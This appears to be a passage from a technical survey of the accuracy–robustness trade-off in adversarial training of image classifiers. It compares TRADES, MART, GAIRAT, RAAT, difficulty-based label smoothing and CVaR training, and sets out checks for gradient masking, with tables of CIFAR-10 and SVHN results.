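For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the researchers left out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. The norm balls around two images can't overlap if the ratio is above 2, which it is for all four datasets. Yang and colleagues give the ratios as three to seven, but that range doesn't cover Restricted ImageNet. The ratios use the whole distance, whereas Zhao and colleagues cite them as using half of it, so the margin is half as large as that citation implies. On MNIST, the ratio falls to about 2.5 at the radius of 0.3 that Croce and Hein used.

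Yang and colleagues then proved that if r-separation holds for all possible inputs, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust within radius $r$. It assigns each input to the class with the closest possible member. An unaltered dog image is at distance 0 from the dogs and at least $2r$ from every other class. If an attacker moves it by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from the dogs and more than $r$ from every other class, so the classifier still answers "dog". They conclude from this that the trade-off on images comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic.

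Building this classifier would require every possible image of every class, which no training set provides. Yang and colleagues cite work by Bubeck and colleagues in which finding a robust and accurate classifier takes far more computation than finding an accurate one. They accept that current methods fall short, and blame poor generalisation. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 16.3 points lower on test images than on training images after plain adversarial training, compared with 6.2 points lower after standard training.

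To test whether poor generalisation explained the loss, the researchers added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised one version of TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1% in clean accuracy and from 54.4% to 62.4% under a ten-step attack. Standard training with dropout had a clean accuracy of 96.7%. On CIFAR-10, the best clean accuracy of any robust method with dropout was 86.4%, still more than seven points below standard training. Poor generalisation therefore explains part of the loss, but most of the loss on CIFAR-10 remained with dropout.

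A sample can also look well separated when the underlying classes are not, because two images are far apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm if even one value differs a lot. If someone drew 60,000 inputs from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution with 10,000 fragile features, the closest pair from different classes would be roughly 4 apart, about 70 times the radius of 0.06. The data would easily pass Yang and colleagues' test, even though no classifier for that distribution can be both 99% accurate and robust. The measured distances show that an attacker can't turn a test image into a known training image of another class, but not that photographs lack useful fragile features.

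Developers should still measure the distance between classes in their own data, because it is an easy way to detect a serious problem. If any two examples from different classes are closer than twice the attack radius, either a label is wrong or the radius is too large for them. If no pair is that close, showing people attacked images is a better test. If people change their answers too, the attack has changed the true class, and the radius should be smaller.

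### Classes that overlap

Some inputs don't have a single correct label. A blurred picture may show a cat or the back of a dog, and no classifier can be right about it every time. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve, given this uncertainty:

$$\beta=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[1-\max_k\Pr(y=k\mid x)\Big].$$

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that requiring robustness increases the Bayes error. A robust classifier must extend each input's label to the whole ball around it. Near a class boundary, these extended labels conflict, which has the same effect as blurring the classes together. They prove that the blurred distribution's Bayes error is at least as high as the original's.

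For example, suppose one class fills the interval from 0 to 1, the other fills the interval from 1 to 2, and the attack radius is 0.1. The Bayes error is zero, but an attacker can push any input within 0.1 of the boundary across it, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 90%.

This example shows that Zhang and Sun's theorem doesn't imply a fall in clean accuracy, although they say that accuracy inevitably falls in the pursuit of robustness. A classifier that splits the classes at 1 achieves the best possible robust accuracy and classifies every unaltered input correctly. Clean accuracy falls only if the best robust boundary lies somewhere else, as it does when one class is more spread out than the other.

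For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun calculate an upper limit of 67.49% on certified robust accuracy, the share of images on which a mathematical proof guarantees robustness. The best certified training method had reached 62.84% by 2023. The two figures are close, which seems to support the limit, but there are two reasons for doubt.

First, the strictest version of Zhang and Sun's (2024) theory counts an input as a failure if its label is uncertain at all. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* cites a relabelling experiment in which more than a third of CIFAR-10 images could receive uncertain labels from people. Under this definition, robust accuracy would be below 67% even with a radius of zero, yet the best standard networks match over 99% of the test labels. Zhang and Sun recognise that practical evaluations are more lenient and derive a separate limit for them.

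The limit also depends on an estimate of how the images of each class are distributed. Zhang and Sun use kernel density estimation, whose smoothing can create overlap that isn't in the data. Yang and colleagues cite other studies that estimated the minimum robust error directly from standard datasets and found that it was zero at the usual radii. The limit is also hard to reconcile with measured robustness. Certified training at 8/255 can reduce accuracy by up to 60%, so the 62.84% figure is almost certainly for a smaller radius, and the limit falls as the radius grows. But the leading RobustBench network has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255 under every known attack. Either it has many adversarial examples that nobody has found, or the limit is too low.

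Overlap does less damage to probabilistic robustness. Zhang and Sun prove that if a classifier may fail on a small share of the perturbations around an input, the highest achievable accuracy rises with that share. The best strategy is then to give each input the most common label among the predictions around it.

To find out whether class overlap caused a loss of accuracy, a developer can have several people label the images that the standard network got right and the adversarially trained one got wrong. If people disagree about most of them, the classes probably overlap there. If they readily agree, for example that an image shows a ship, something else caused the loss.

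### Attacks that leave the realistic images

Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and the small part of image space that contains realistic images is called the data manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) suggests that adversarial training lowers accuracy because ordinary attacks produce images outside this manifold. The network must learn to resist noise patterns that never occur in realistic images, in addition to learning the task.

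They tested this on images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly rotated, shifted, stretched and resized. Because they generated the images themselves, they knew the manifold exactly and could measure how far any image lay from it. Ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold almost at a right angle. They then searched for adversarial examples on the manifold by changing only properties such as rotation and scale, and found some, though with more difficulty than ordinary ones.

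As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, test accuracy improved and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. This makes sense because a misclassified realistic image is an error on a new image. The success of ordinary attacks hardly depended on test accuracy. Stutz and colleagues conclude that better generalisation doesn't reduce ordinary robustness.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) had suggested the opposite. On a curve it fitted to 18 ImageNet networks, the $\ell_\infty$ change needed to fool a network falls from about 0.046 at 60% accuracy to 0.016 at 80%. But those networks had different architectures, so the differences in robustness may come from architecture rather than accuracy. Stutz and colleagues kept the network fixed and varied only the amount of data.

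Adversarial training is an important exception to their conclusion, because its robustness did depend on test accuracy, unlike that of the other methods. On the letters and on pictures of clothing, it also gave lower clean accuracy than standard training. On the letters, it needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match standard training's clean accuracy. That is encouraging, but the letters are much simpler than photographs, and the ratio may not carry over to them.

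Results on realistic changes support the explanation. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image. They report that accuracy under the worst such change rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. A developer can compare training against rotations with training against pixel noise. If only the pixel-noise training lowers clean accuracy, the kind of perturbation is responsible, and the developer should ask whether attackers in the intended use can really alter individual pixels.

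### Which losses are removable, and what "inherent" means

Developers can enlarge a network, collect more data and improve the training method. They can also shrink the radius or change the type of perturbation if their choice was stricter than the intended use requires. Changing the training can't remove overlap between classes, though a sharper camera might make the cat and the dog distinguishable. The accuracy lost by giving up fragile features is permanent only if the data contain no sturdier features to replace them. Tsipras and colleagues constructed their distribution so that this is true, but nobody has established it for photographs.

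The two sides of the dispute mean different things by an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Tsipras and colleagues proved that some distributions have one, while Yang and colleagues argue that standard image datasets don't. These positions are compatible, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, states the trade-off theorem only for certain distributions. The stripes that Zhang and colleagues used to motivate TRADES are another example of a distribution with the trade-off.

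The main disagreement is whether photographs resemble these distributions. Raghunathan and colleagues point to people, who recognise objects accurately and aren't fooled by imperceptible changes, as proof that a robust and accurate classifier exists. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that a classifier can be robust and fairly accurate, but not that it can be as accurate as the best standard network.

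The sides also differ over what counts as the true label. Stutz and colleagues object that the attacker in Tsipras and colleagues' example changes it. In the version with 10,000 fragile features, even when the sturdy feature is right, the features of a typical attacked input make the other class over three million times more likely than the original one. If the true label is the most probable class given the features, the objection is correct. But robust accuracy is normally scored against the original label, and by that standard the 19% limit holds. People decide the label of a photograph, and they still see a dog when every fragile feature points to "cat".

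On CIFAR-10, developers have recovered much of the lost accuracy by using a very large network and many synthetic training images. Their result is within about a point of RobustBench's standard network, but still almost six points behind the best standard model. No experiment has separated how much of this larger gap comes from fragile features and how much from data, network size or training method. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle, and links it mainly to the features that networks learn.

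## Adjusting the loss and the attack strength

Ordinary adversarial training attacks every image at the same radius and penalises only the prediction on the attacked copy. Researchers have tried to recover clean accuracy by adding other terms to the loss or by attacking some images less strongly than others. These changes need no extra data or larger network. Their gains are usually one or two percentage points, and some disappear under a stronger attack.

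### TRADES and its weight

TRADES turns the sum of natural and boundary error into a loss with one term for each. If $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for image $x$, the usual form is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(x,y;\theta)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. The loss on the unaltered image rewards accuracy. The divergence penalises any change in the prediction under attack, whether or not the prediction was right. The weight $\beta$ sets how much stability counts against accuracy. (Zhang and colleagues write it as $1/\lambda$.)

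A training step resembles the PGD procedure, but the attack maximises the divergence instead of the loss. It has to start a tiny random distance from the image, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the image itself.

Suppose two networks have to label a photograph of a cat as "cat" or "dog". Under attack, both give "cat" a probability of 0.6, but on the unaltered photograph one is more confident:

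| | Confident network | Hesitant network |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "cat", unaltered | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Probability of "cat", attacked | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Clean loss | 0.105 | 0.357 |
| Divergence | 0.226 | 0.022 |
| TRADES loss, weight 1 | 0.332 | 0.378 |
| TRADES loss, weight 6 | 1.463 | 0.486 |

The TRADES loss is lower for the confident network at a weight of 1 and for the hesitant network at a weight of 6. PGD training would give both the same loss because it uses only the prediction on the attacked image. A network this hesitant on every image will misclassify some borderline ones, so a larger weight tends to lower clean accuracy.

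Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on a small CIFAR-10 network, which they attacked with twenty steps of PGD. The last column gives the share of attacked inputs at which each increase in the weight breaks even.

| Weight | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Break-even share for the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 19% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 22% |
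| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 34% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 49% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 61% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 75% |

The usual weight on CIFAR-10 is 6. That suits a benchmark that attacks every image, but on this network even raising the weight from 3 to 4 helps overall only if attackers alter most inputs. The trade-off is better on a larger network. When Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 1 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 88.64% to 84.92% and robust accuracy rose from 49.14% to 56.61%, so the break-even share of attacked inputs was 33%. On MNIST, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

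Developers can make a similar trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness by changing the training radius instead of using TRADES. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, cite earlier work in which plain adversarial training with an adjusted radius matched the trade-offs of newer losses. In their own experiments, halving the training radius to 4/255 raised a small network's clean accuracy from 84.07% to 88.51% and lowered its accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 43.10% to 36.57%.

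MART concentrates the penalty on images that the network gets wrong. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes the experiment behind it, in which a network trained with PGD misclassified 13% of its training images. When the researchers left those images unattacked during training, robustness dropped sharply, but leaving the same number of correctly classified images unattacked made little difference. MART therefore multiplies the TRADES penalty by $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true label on the unaltered image. With a weight of 6, an image with $p_y$ = 0.9 gets an effective weight of 0.6, and one with $p_y$ = 0.2 gets 4.8. MART also replaces the clean loss with a loss on the attacked image. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) explains that this loss includes a margin term,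 which widens the gap between the probability of the true label and that of the most likely wrong label. The results were disappointing in the tests in *Robust Alignment*, where a small CIFAR-10 network had the same robust accuracy under AutoAttack with MART as with PGD training (46.7%) but a lower clean accuracy (77.93% compared with 82.92%).

### Changing the definition of robust error

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang et al., 2022) suggests that the trade-off comes partly from the usual definition of robust error, which requires the prediction everywhere in the norm ball to match the correct answer at its centre. If the correct answer changes slightly within the ball, this definition penalises a network that gives the right probabilities everywhere.

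For example, suppose two equally common images lie within each other's norm balls. The true probability of "cat" is 0.9 for one and 0.7 for the other, perhaps because the second is blurrier. For simplicity, let the attacker choose only between these two images. The usual robust error, measured by KL divergence, is then 0.135 for a network that gives the true probabilities, but only 0.032 for one that outputs 0.8 for both. Training would therefore favour the second network, even though it fails to reflect a real difference between the images.

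Their alternative is the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE. It compares the prediction at each altered image $x'$ with the true probabilities $p^*$ at that same image:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(x')\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big)\Big].$$

In the example, SCORE is zero for the true probabilities and 0.037 for the network that outputs 0.8. SCORE still uses the worst point in the ball, but the network that minimises it is now the one that outputs the true probabilities.

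Nobody knows the true probabilities at an altered image, so developers can't calculate SCORE directly. The solution is to replace the KL divergence with a true distance $D$, which obeys the triangle inequality:

$$D\big(p^*(x'),p_\theta(x')\big)\le D\big(p^*(x),p_\theta(x')\big)+D\big(p^*(x),p^*(x')\big).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the network. Reducing the usual robust error, measured with $D$, therefore also reduces an upper limit on SCORE.

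The argument is sound, but it may explain only a small part of the lost accuracy on photographs. Both networks in the example answer "cat" for both images, so their clean and robust accuracies are identical. The definition affects accuracy only if it moves the decision boundary, which is most likely among ambiguous images. People rarely change their answer when a clear photograph changes by 8/255. Pang and colleagues only suppose that the mismatch is one of the essential reasons for the trade-off.

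### Should training attack boundary examples more or less?

Some training images lie so close to the decision boundary that a very weak attack changes the model's prediction. Researchers disagree about how to treat these images.

GAIRAT gives more weight to the images on which the network is least secure. It counts how many PGD steps an attack needs to fool the network on each image, and the fewer the steps, the more the image counts in the loss. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) explains that the weights average 1 and that all images count equally for an initial period of training. The original paper, *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), presents the method partly as a remedy for robust overfitting.

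The number of steps is a crude measure because it takes only a few values and depends on the path of the attack. MAIL, from *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021), uses the margin, which is the probability of the true label minus that of the most probable wrong label. If these are 0.5 and 0.4, the margin is 0.1 and the image gets a large weight.

MMA and HAT do the opposite and demand less on images near the decision boundary. A full-strength attack can push such an image deep into the region of another class. The network then has to bend its boundary around that one image, which may harm accuracy on new images. MMA adapts the perturbation radius to each image's distance from the boundary. HAT adds artificial helper examples to the training data for a similar purpose.

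*Robust Alignment* collects published results for small CIFAR-10 networks. In the first row, the developers averaged the network's weights over the course of training, a common way to improve generalisation.

| Method | Treatment of boundary examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | Same as other images | 83.50% | 49.89% |
| GAIRAT | More weight | 78.70% | 37.70% |
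| MAIL | More weight | 79.50% | 39.60% |
| MMA | Weaker attack | 85.50% | 37.20% |

GAIRAT and MAIL do worse than the simple method on both measures. MMA gains two points of clean accuracy but loses almost 13 points of robust accuracy, so it is more reliable only if attackers alter fewer than 14% of inputs. HAT also gains clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 but loses less robust accuracy, with 59.19% clean and 23.75% robust accuracy, compared with 56.56% and 25.02% for PGD training.

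These figures come from different papers and vary widely. For MAIL on CIFAR-100, *Robust Alignment* lists a clean accuracy of 60.74% in one comparison and 46.50% in another that uses a similar network. A difference of a few points between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### The Robust Alignment experiment

*Robust Alignment*, from April 2026, tests the disagreement more directly. The researchers define a boundary example as an image that the network classifies correctly but that a perturbation of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual radius, can push across the decision boundary. They trained a small CIFAR-10 network with PGD and changed the attack strength to either 0.8/255 or zero for one group of images at a time.

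Weakening the attacks on boundary examples barely changed the network's robustness, and a suitable strength improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the other images greatly reduced robustness. This counts against the reasoning behind GAIRAT, since the images it emphasises contributed almost nothing to robustness.

The contrast may be partly due to group size. Few correctly classified images are likely to lie that close to the boundary, so weakening the attack on all the others changes far more of the training. A fairer control would weaken the attack on an equal number of randomly chosen images. The baseline also left misclassified images unattacked, a choice that greatly reduced robustness in the experiment that motivated MART.

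The researchers' own method, RAAT, uses the weak attack on any image that it can fool and the full attack on the rest. It also adds an interpolation regulariser, a penalty that makes predictions change gradually between altered versions of an image:

1. Make two copies of a training image with different random crops and flips.
2. Attack both copies.
3. Blend the attacked copies pixel by pixel in a random proportion.
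4. Blend the network's predictions on the two unattacked copies in the same proportion.
5. Penalise the difference between the prediction on the blended image and the blended predictions.

If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.7 on the other, and the blend is 30% of the first and 70% of the second, the target is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.76. An older method, Cons-AT, only requires the network to make similar predictions on the two attacked copies. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs.

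| Dataset and network | PGD | Cons-AT | RAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.42% / 47.72% | 83.69% / 47.94% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 87.49% / 50.96% | 86.90% / 50.83% | 87.54% / 51.76% |
| CIFAR-100, small | 56.56% / 25.02% | 58.53% / 25.39% | 58.53% / 25.65% |
| CIFAR-100, large | 59.95% / 27.27% | 60.84% / 27.74% | 59.89% / 27.81% |

RAAT improves on PGD training in robust accuracy in all four comparisons and in clean accuracy in three. It avoids the usual trade-off between the two, but the gains are small. On the small networks, Cons-AT already provides most of the gains, and RAAT adds at most 0.3 points, about as much as results vary between runs. Adding RAAT's ideas to a stronger recent method raised a small CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and its robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%.

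*Robust Alignment* ranks methods by the average of clean and robust accuracy, which equals reliability when attackers alter half of all inputs. In one comparison on CIFAR-100, RAAT has the best average, at 42.09% against 41.59% for MAIL. But if attackers alter only 10% of inputs, MAIL is more reliable, at 56.9% against 55.2% for RAAT.

### Hard examples

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* measures a training image's difficulty by how often the network misclassifies the unaltered image in the first 90 epochs. Removing the 10,000 hardest images from training raised a large CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered its clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest images lowered robust accuracy to 49.71% and had almost no effect on clean accuracy.

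Another experiment suggests why. Standard training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave 77.60% clean accuracy, almost as much as training on the 10,000 easiest (78.46%). Adversarial training on the hardest images gave 19.92% clean and 8.68% robust accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. The hard images evidently contain useful information about their classes, but very little of it survives an attack.

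The proposed remedy keeps the hard images but trains the network to be less confident on them. Training normally pushes the probability of the labelled class towards 1. Here the target is $1-(1-\lambda)s$, where $s$ is the image's difficulty from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ is the target for the hardest image. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, an image of difficulty 0.5 has a target of 0.85, and the other nine classes share the remaining 0.15. The results below use a strong adaptive attack.

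| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| PGD without the hardest 10% of images | 86.44% | 52.56% |
| PGD, same smoothing for every image | 86.96% | 51.99% |
| PGD, smoothing by difficulty | 87.13% | 54.03% |
| TRADES | 85.66% | 54.08% |
| TRADES, smoothing by difficulty | 85.36% | 55.19% |

Smoothing by difficulty raises the robust accuracy of PGD training by 2.2 points while barely lowering clean accuracy. It therefore raises reliability if attackers alter more than about 3% of inputs. On CIFAR-100, it raised the clean accuracy of TRADES from 60.78% to 63.32% and its robust accuracy from 28.05% to 29.68%. Adding averaged weights and training for longer brought the CIFAR-10 network to 87.14% clean and 55.91% robust accuracy.

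This success may be compatible with MART, even though MART emphasises misclassified images. MART's experiment left those images unattacked instead of removing them, and unattacked hard images may teach the network features that an attacker can reverse. The two approaches also work together in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, where smoothing by difficulty raised MART's robust accuracy from 52.19% to 53.18% and left its clean accuracy almost unchanged.

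### Varying the strength for the whole network

SORA, the single-step method of Teymourian and colleagues, adapts the attack to the current state of the network instead of to each image. It estimates how nearly linear the loss is around recent training images, with a score $v$ that is close to 1 when a single step works well, and sets the largest step to

$$\alpha^*=\min\Big(\alpha_{\max},\,\frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\Big).$$

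With SORA's settings of $\alpha_0$ = 0.02 and $\alpha_{\max}$ = 16/255, the largest step is about 5/255 when $v$ is 0 and 10/255 when $v$ is 0.5. Each colour value moves by a random amount up to that limit. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images on which single-step training often collapses, SORA reached 84.88% clean and 35.54% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The best of the other single-step methods in the same table reached 81.43% clean but only 1.89% robust accuracy.

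Hou and Liu (September 2026) tried to make one network serve for a whole range of attack strengths. Their network receives the expected strength as an extra input. A small added component converts that number into a scale and a shift for each channel of the network's internal signals, which adds 4.6% to the number of weights. During training, the strength varies at random between 0 and 8/255, with extra emphasis on unaltered images. These are the results for small CIFAR-10 networks:

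| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD at 8/255 | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, trained at 1/255 | 93.09% | 20.50% | 7.12% |
| Plain, trained at 4/255 | 88.51% | 36.57% | 26.78% |
| Plain, trained at 8/255 | 84.07% | 43.10% | 31.29% |
| Conditional, set to 0 | 93.85% | 11.68% | not given |
| Conditional, set to 8/255 | 87.44% | 45.16% | 25.28% |

Hou and Liu's headline result is 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% accuracy under PGD, but to achieve it, someone must give the network the strength of each attack. An attacker won't provide that information, and Hou and Liu leave unknown attack strengths to future work. A developer who fixes the setting at 8/255 gets 87.44% clean accuracy, 3.4 points more than plain training at that radius, but loses six points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Plain training is then more reliable if attackers alter more than about 36% of inputs.

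The plain baseline is weak. Its robust accuracy of 31.29% is more than 15 points below what *Robust Alignment* reports for PGD training on the same architecture. Robust overfitting may be responsible, since Hou and Liu trained for 200 epochs and mention no early stopping.

### How a false gain shows up

The clearest warning is a gain under PGD that shrinks or reverses under a stronger attack. The table compares methods with plain PGD training, in percentage points of robust accuracy:

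| Method and dataset | Gain under PGD | Gain under a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| MART, CIFAR-10 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Smoothing by difficulty, SVHN | 23.7 | 6.8 |
| Hou and Liu's network, CIFAR-10, small | 2.1 | −6.0 |
| Hou and Liu's network, CIFAR-10, large | 1.5 | −13.0 |

Hou and Liu write that their network matches or surpasses the best plain network under all three attacks they tried, but their own AutoAttack results contradict this. The SVHN gain is real, but it is less than a third as large under AutoAttack as under PGD. Part of the reason may be that researchers tended to design earlier methods against PGD because AutoAttack was still fairly new, as *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) notes.

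The cause is often gradient masking, in which the network's gradients no longer lead an attack towards the adversarial examples that exist. Training can produce this unintentionally. In experiments on MNIST, *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) found that a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks had a lower training loss under gradient-based $\ell_2$ attacks than a network trained against those $\ell_2$ attacks, because the first network's gradients were masked. An optimiser can therefore reduce the training loss by masking gradients instead of making the network robust.

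One way to detect this is to attack the network with a version of PGD that rescales its raw outputs before calculating the loss. A robust network should withstand this attack about as well as ordinary PGD. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) found that GAIRAT was vulnerable to it, and *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* found the same tendency in MAIL.

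TRADES also sometimes produces inflated robustness scores, which *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) attributes to gradient masking. The paper advises against fully trusting unmodified TRADES as a baseline when there are more than two classes.

Developers can run several cheap checks before AutoAttack:

- **Compare FGSM with AutoAttack across models.** *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found that the two accuracies rise and fall together among models with working gradients, so a model far from this pattern is suspect.
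- **Make the radius enormous.** If the attack may turn any image uniformly grey, accuracy should fall to about zero. If it doesn't, the attack is failing.
- **Watch the gradient's direction during single-step training.** Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient at the start of the attack with the gradient at the attacked image. In one run, the two began to diverge about 50 batches before PGD accuracy visibly collapsed. The comparison costs almost nothing, because training already calculates both gradients.

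Choosing the checkpoint by its accuracy on the test images can also create a false gain, because the best epoch is partly lucky. In Rice and colleagues' experiment this added only 0.2 points, but RAAT's advantage over Cons-AT on the small CIFAR-10 network is about the same size. *Robust Alignment* uses the epoch with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD and does not mention a separate set of images for choosing it. With 10,000 test images and a robust accuracy near 50%, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of half a point. Comparisons this close therefore need several training runs as well as held-out images.

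A new method may only trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy at a rate that existing methods already offer. Increasing the TRADES weight from 2 to 3 raised robust accuracy by 1.45 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.40. If a new method shows similar changes relative to TRADES at a weight of 2, users could get the same result by raising the weight. Researchers should therefore tune the baseline's weight until its clean accuracy matches the new method's, then compare robust accuracy.

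## Training against random perturbations

The methods described so far train against an attacker, even when they weaken the attack on some images. A camera in a locked factory has to cope with sensor noise, but probably not with anyone trying to fool it. In that setting, adversarial training would give up clean accuracy to resist perturbations that almost never occur. Several methods train for probabilistic robustness instead.

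### Training on noisy copies

Corruption training replaces the attack with a random draw:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim P(\cdot\mid x)}\big[L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\big].$$

For each training image, the developer changes every colour value by a random amount, for instance between −8 and 8 levels. The network trains on the noisy copy with the original label, with fresh noise on each pass through the data. This requires no attack, so it takes no longer than standard training.

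Zhao cites theoretical and experimental evidence that corruption training improves probabilistic robustness and that the improvement carries over well to new images. PRBench supports the second point, reporting a train-test gap under noise of 4.8 points for uniform-noise training and 11.4 for PGD training.

The strength of the training noise affects robustness. A small CIFAR-10 network trained on Gaussian noise keeps 85.3% of its correct answers under uniform noise of radius 0.12, while one trained on uniform noise keeps only 70.5%. The likely reason is that Gaussian noise is stronger at the same nominal radius, as its greater damage to the standard network suggests. Developers who expect strong noise should therefore train on noise at least that strong.

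### Tolerating a small share of failures

Corruption training minimises the average loss, so a few very bad perturbations may hardly affect the result. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposed a compromise between the average and the worst case. The developer chooses a tolerance $\rho$, and the network counts as failing on an image only if more than a share $\rho$ of random perturbations cause an error. *It Begins with a Boundary* (2026), a geometric study of the approach, describes it as an attempt to reduce the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in adversarial training.

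For a general loss, the quantity to minimise is the smallest number that the loss exceeds for at most a share $\rho$ of perturbations. This is hard to minimise directly, so Robey and colleagues minimise an upper bound, the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the mean loss over the worst share $\rho$ of perturbations.

Suppose ten random perturbations of one image give these losses:

0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9, 1.5, 3.0

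With $\rho$ = 0.2, the possible training targets are:

| Target | Value | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss (corruption training) | 0.70 | 7.0/10 |
| Loss that at most 20% exceed | 0.90 | only 1.5 and 3.0 are higher |
| CVaR | 2.25 | (1.5 + 3.0)/2 |
| Worst sampled loss | 3.00 | largest value |

In the example, the original goal leaves out the two worst perturbations, but CVaR awkwardly averages over exactly those two. Training with CVaR is still much milder than adversarial training, because random draws rarely come close to the perturbation an attacker would find.

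The algorithm avoids sorting the losses by using another formula for CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}=\min_\alpha\Big[\alpha+\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\max\big(L(x+\delta,y;\theta)-\alpha,\,0\big)\Big].$$

1. Draw several random perturbations of each image and calculate their losses.
2. Choose a cut-off $\alpha$. Raise it if more than a share $\rho$ of the losses lie above it, and lower it if fewer do.
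3. Repeat step 2 a few times, with new perturbations.
4. Change the network's weights to reduce the amount by which losses exceed the cut-off.

In the example, three losses exceed a cut-off of 0.5, so the cut-off should rise. Only one loss exceeds a cut-off of 2, so that cut-off should fall. Two losses exceed 0.9, and the formula gives 0.9 + (0.6 + 2.1)/(10 × 0.2) = 2.25, as before.

CVaR is the average loss when $\rho$ is 1, and it approaches the worst-case loss as $\rho$ approaches zero. The number of samples limits how small $\rho$ can usefully be. With 20 perturbations per image, as in PRBench, a $\rho$ of 0.01 would make the tail a fifth of one perturbation, so the estimate would be the largest of the 20 losses.

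### The original results

Robey and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks under uniform noise with a radius of 8/255, drawing 100 noisy copies of each test image. The last column gives the share of all images for which the network labelled at least 99% of the copies correctly. DALE is another form of adversarial training.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on noisy copies | Accuracy under PGD | Correct on at least 99% of copies |
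|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38% | 91.31% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Noisy copies | 94.21% | 91.15% | 1.08% | 79.19% |
| PGD | 84.38% | 84.15% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| DALE | 84.83% | 84.69% | 50.02% | 82.90% |
| CVaR | 93.82% | 93.77% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

CVaR training lowered clean accuracy by about half a point, and noise then barely reduced the network's accuracy. CVaR training beat the best alternative in the last column by 5.65 points, slightly less than the "more than six" the paper claims. On SVHN, it had the highest clean accuracy (95.00%) and led the last column by 1.8 points. On MNIST, it led by only 0.2 points. It gave almost no protection against attacks on CIFAR-10 or SVHN.

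The second row weakens this comparison. Training on noisy copies did no better than standard training, even when tested on noisy copies, whereas in PRBench it clearly helps. Much of CVaR training's lead may therefore come from a poor baseline.

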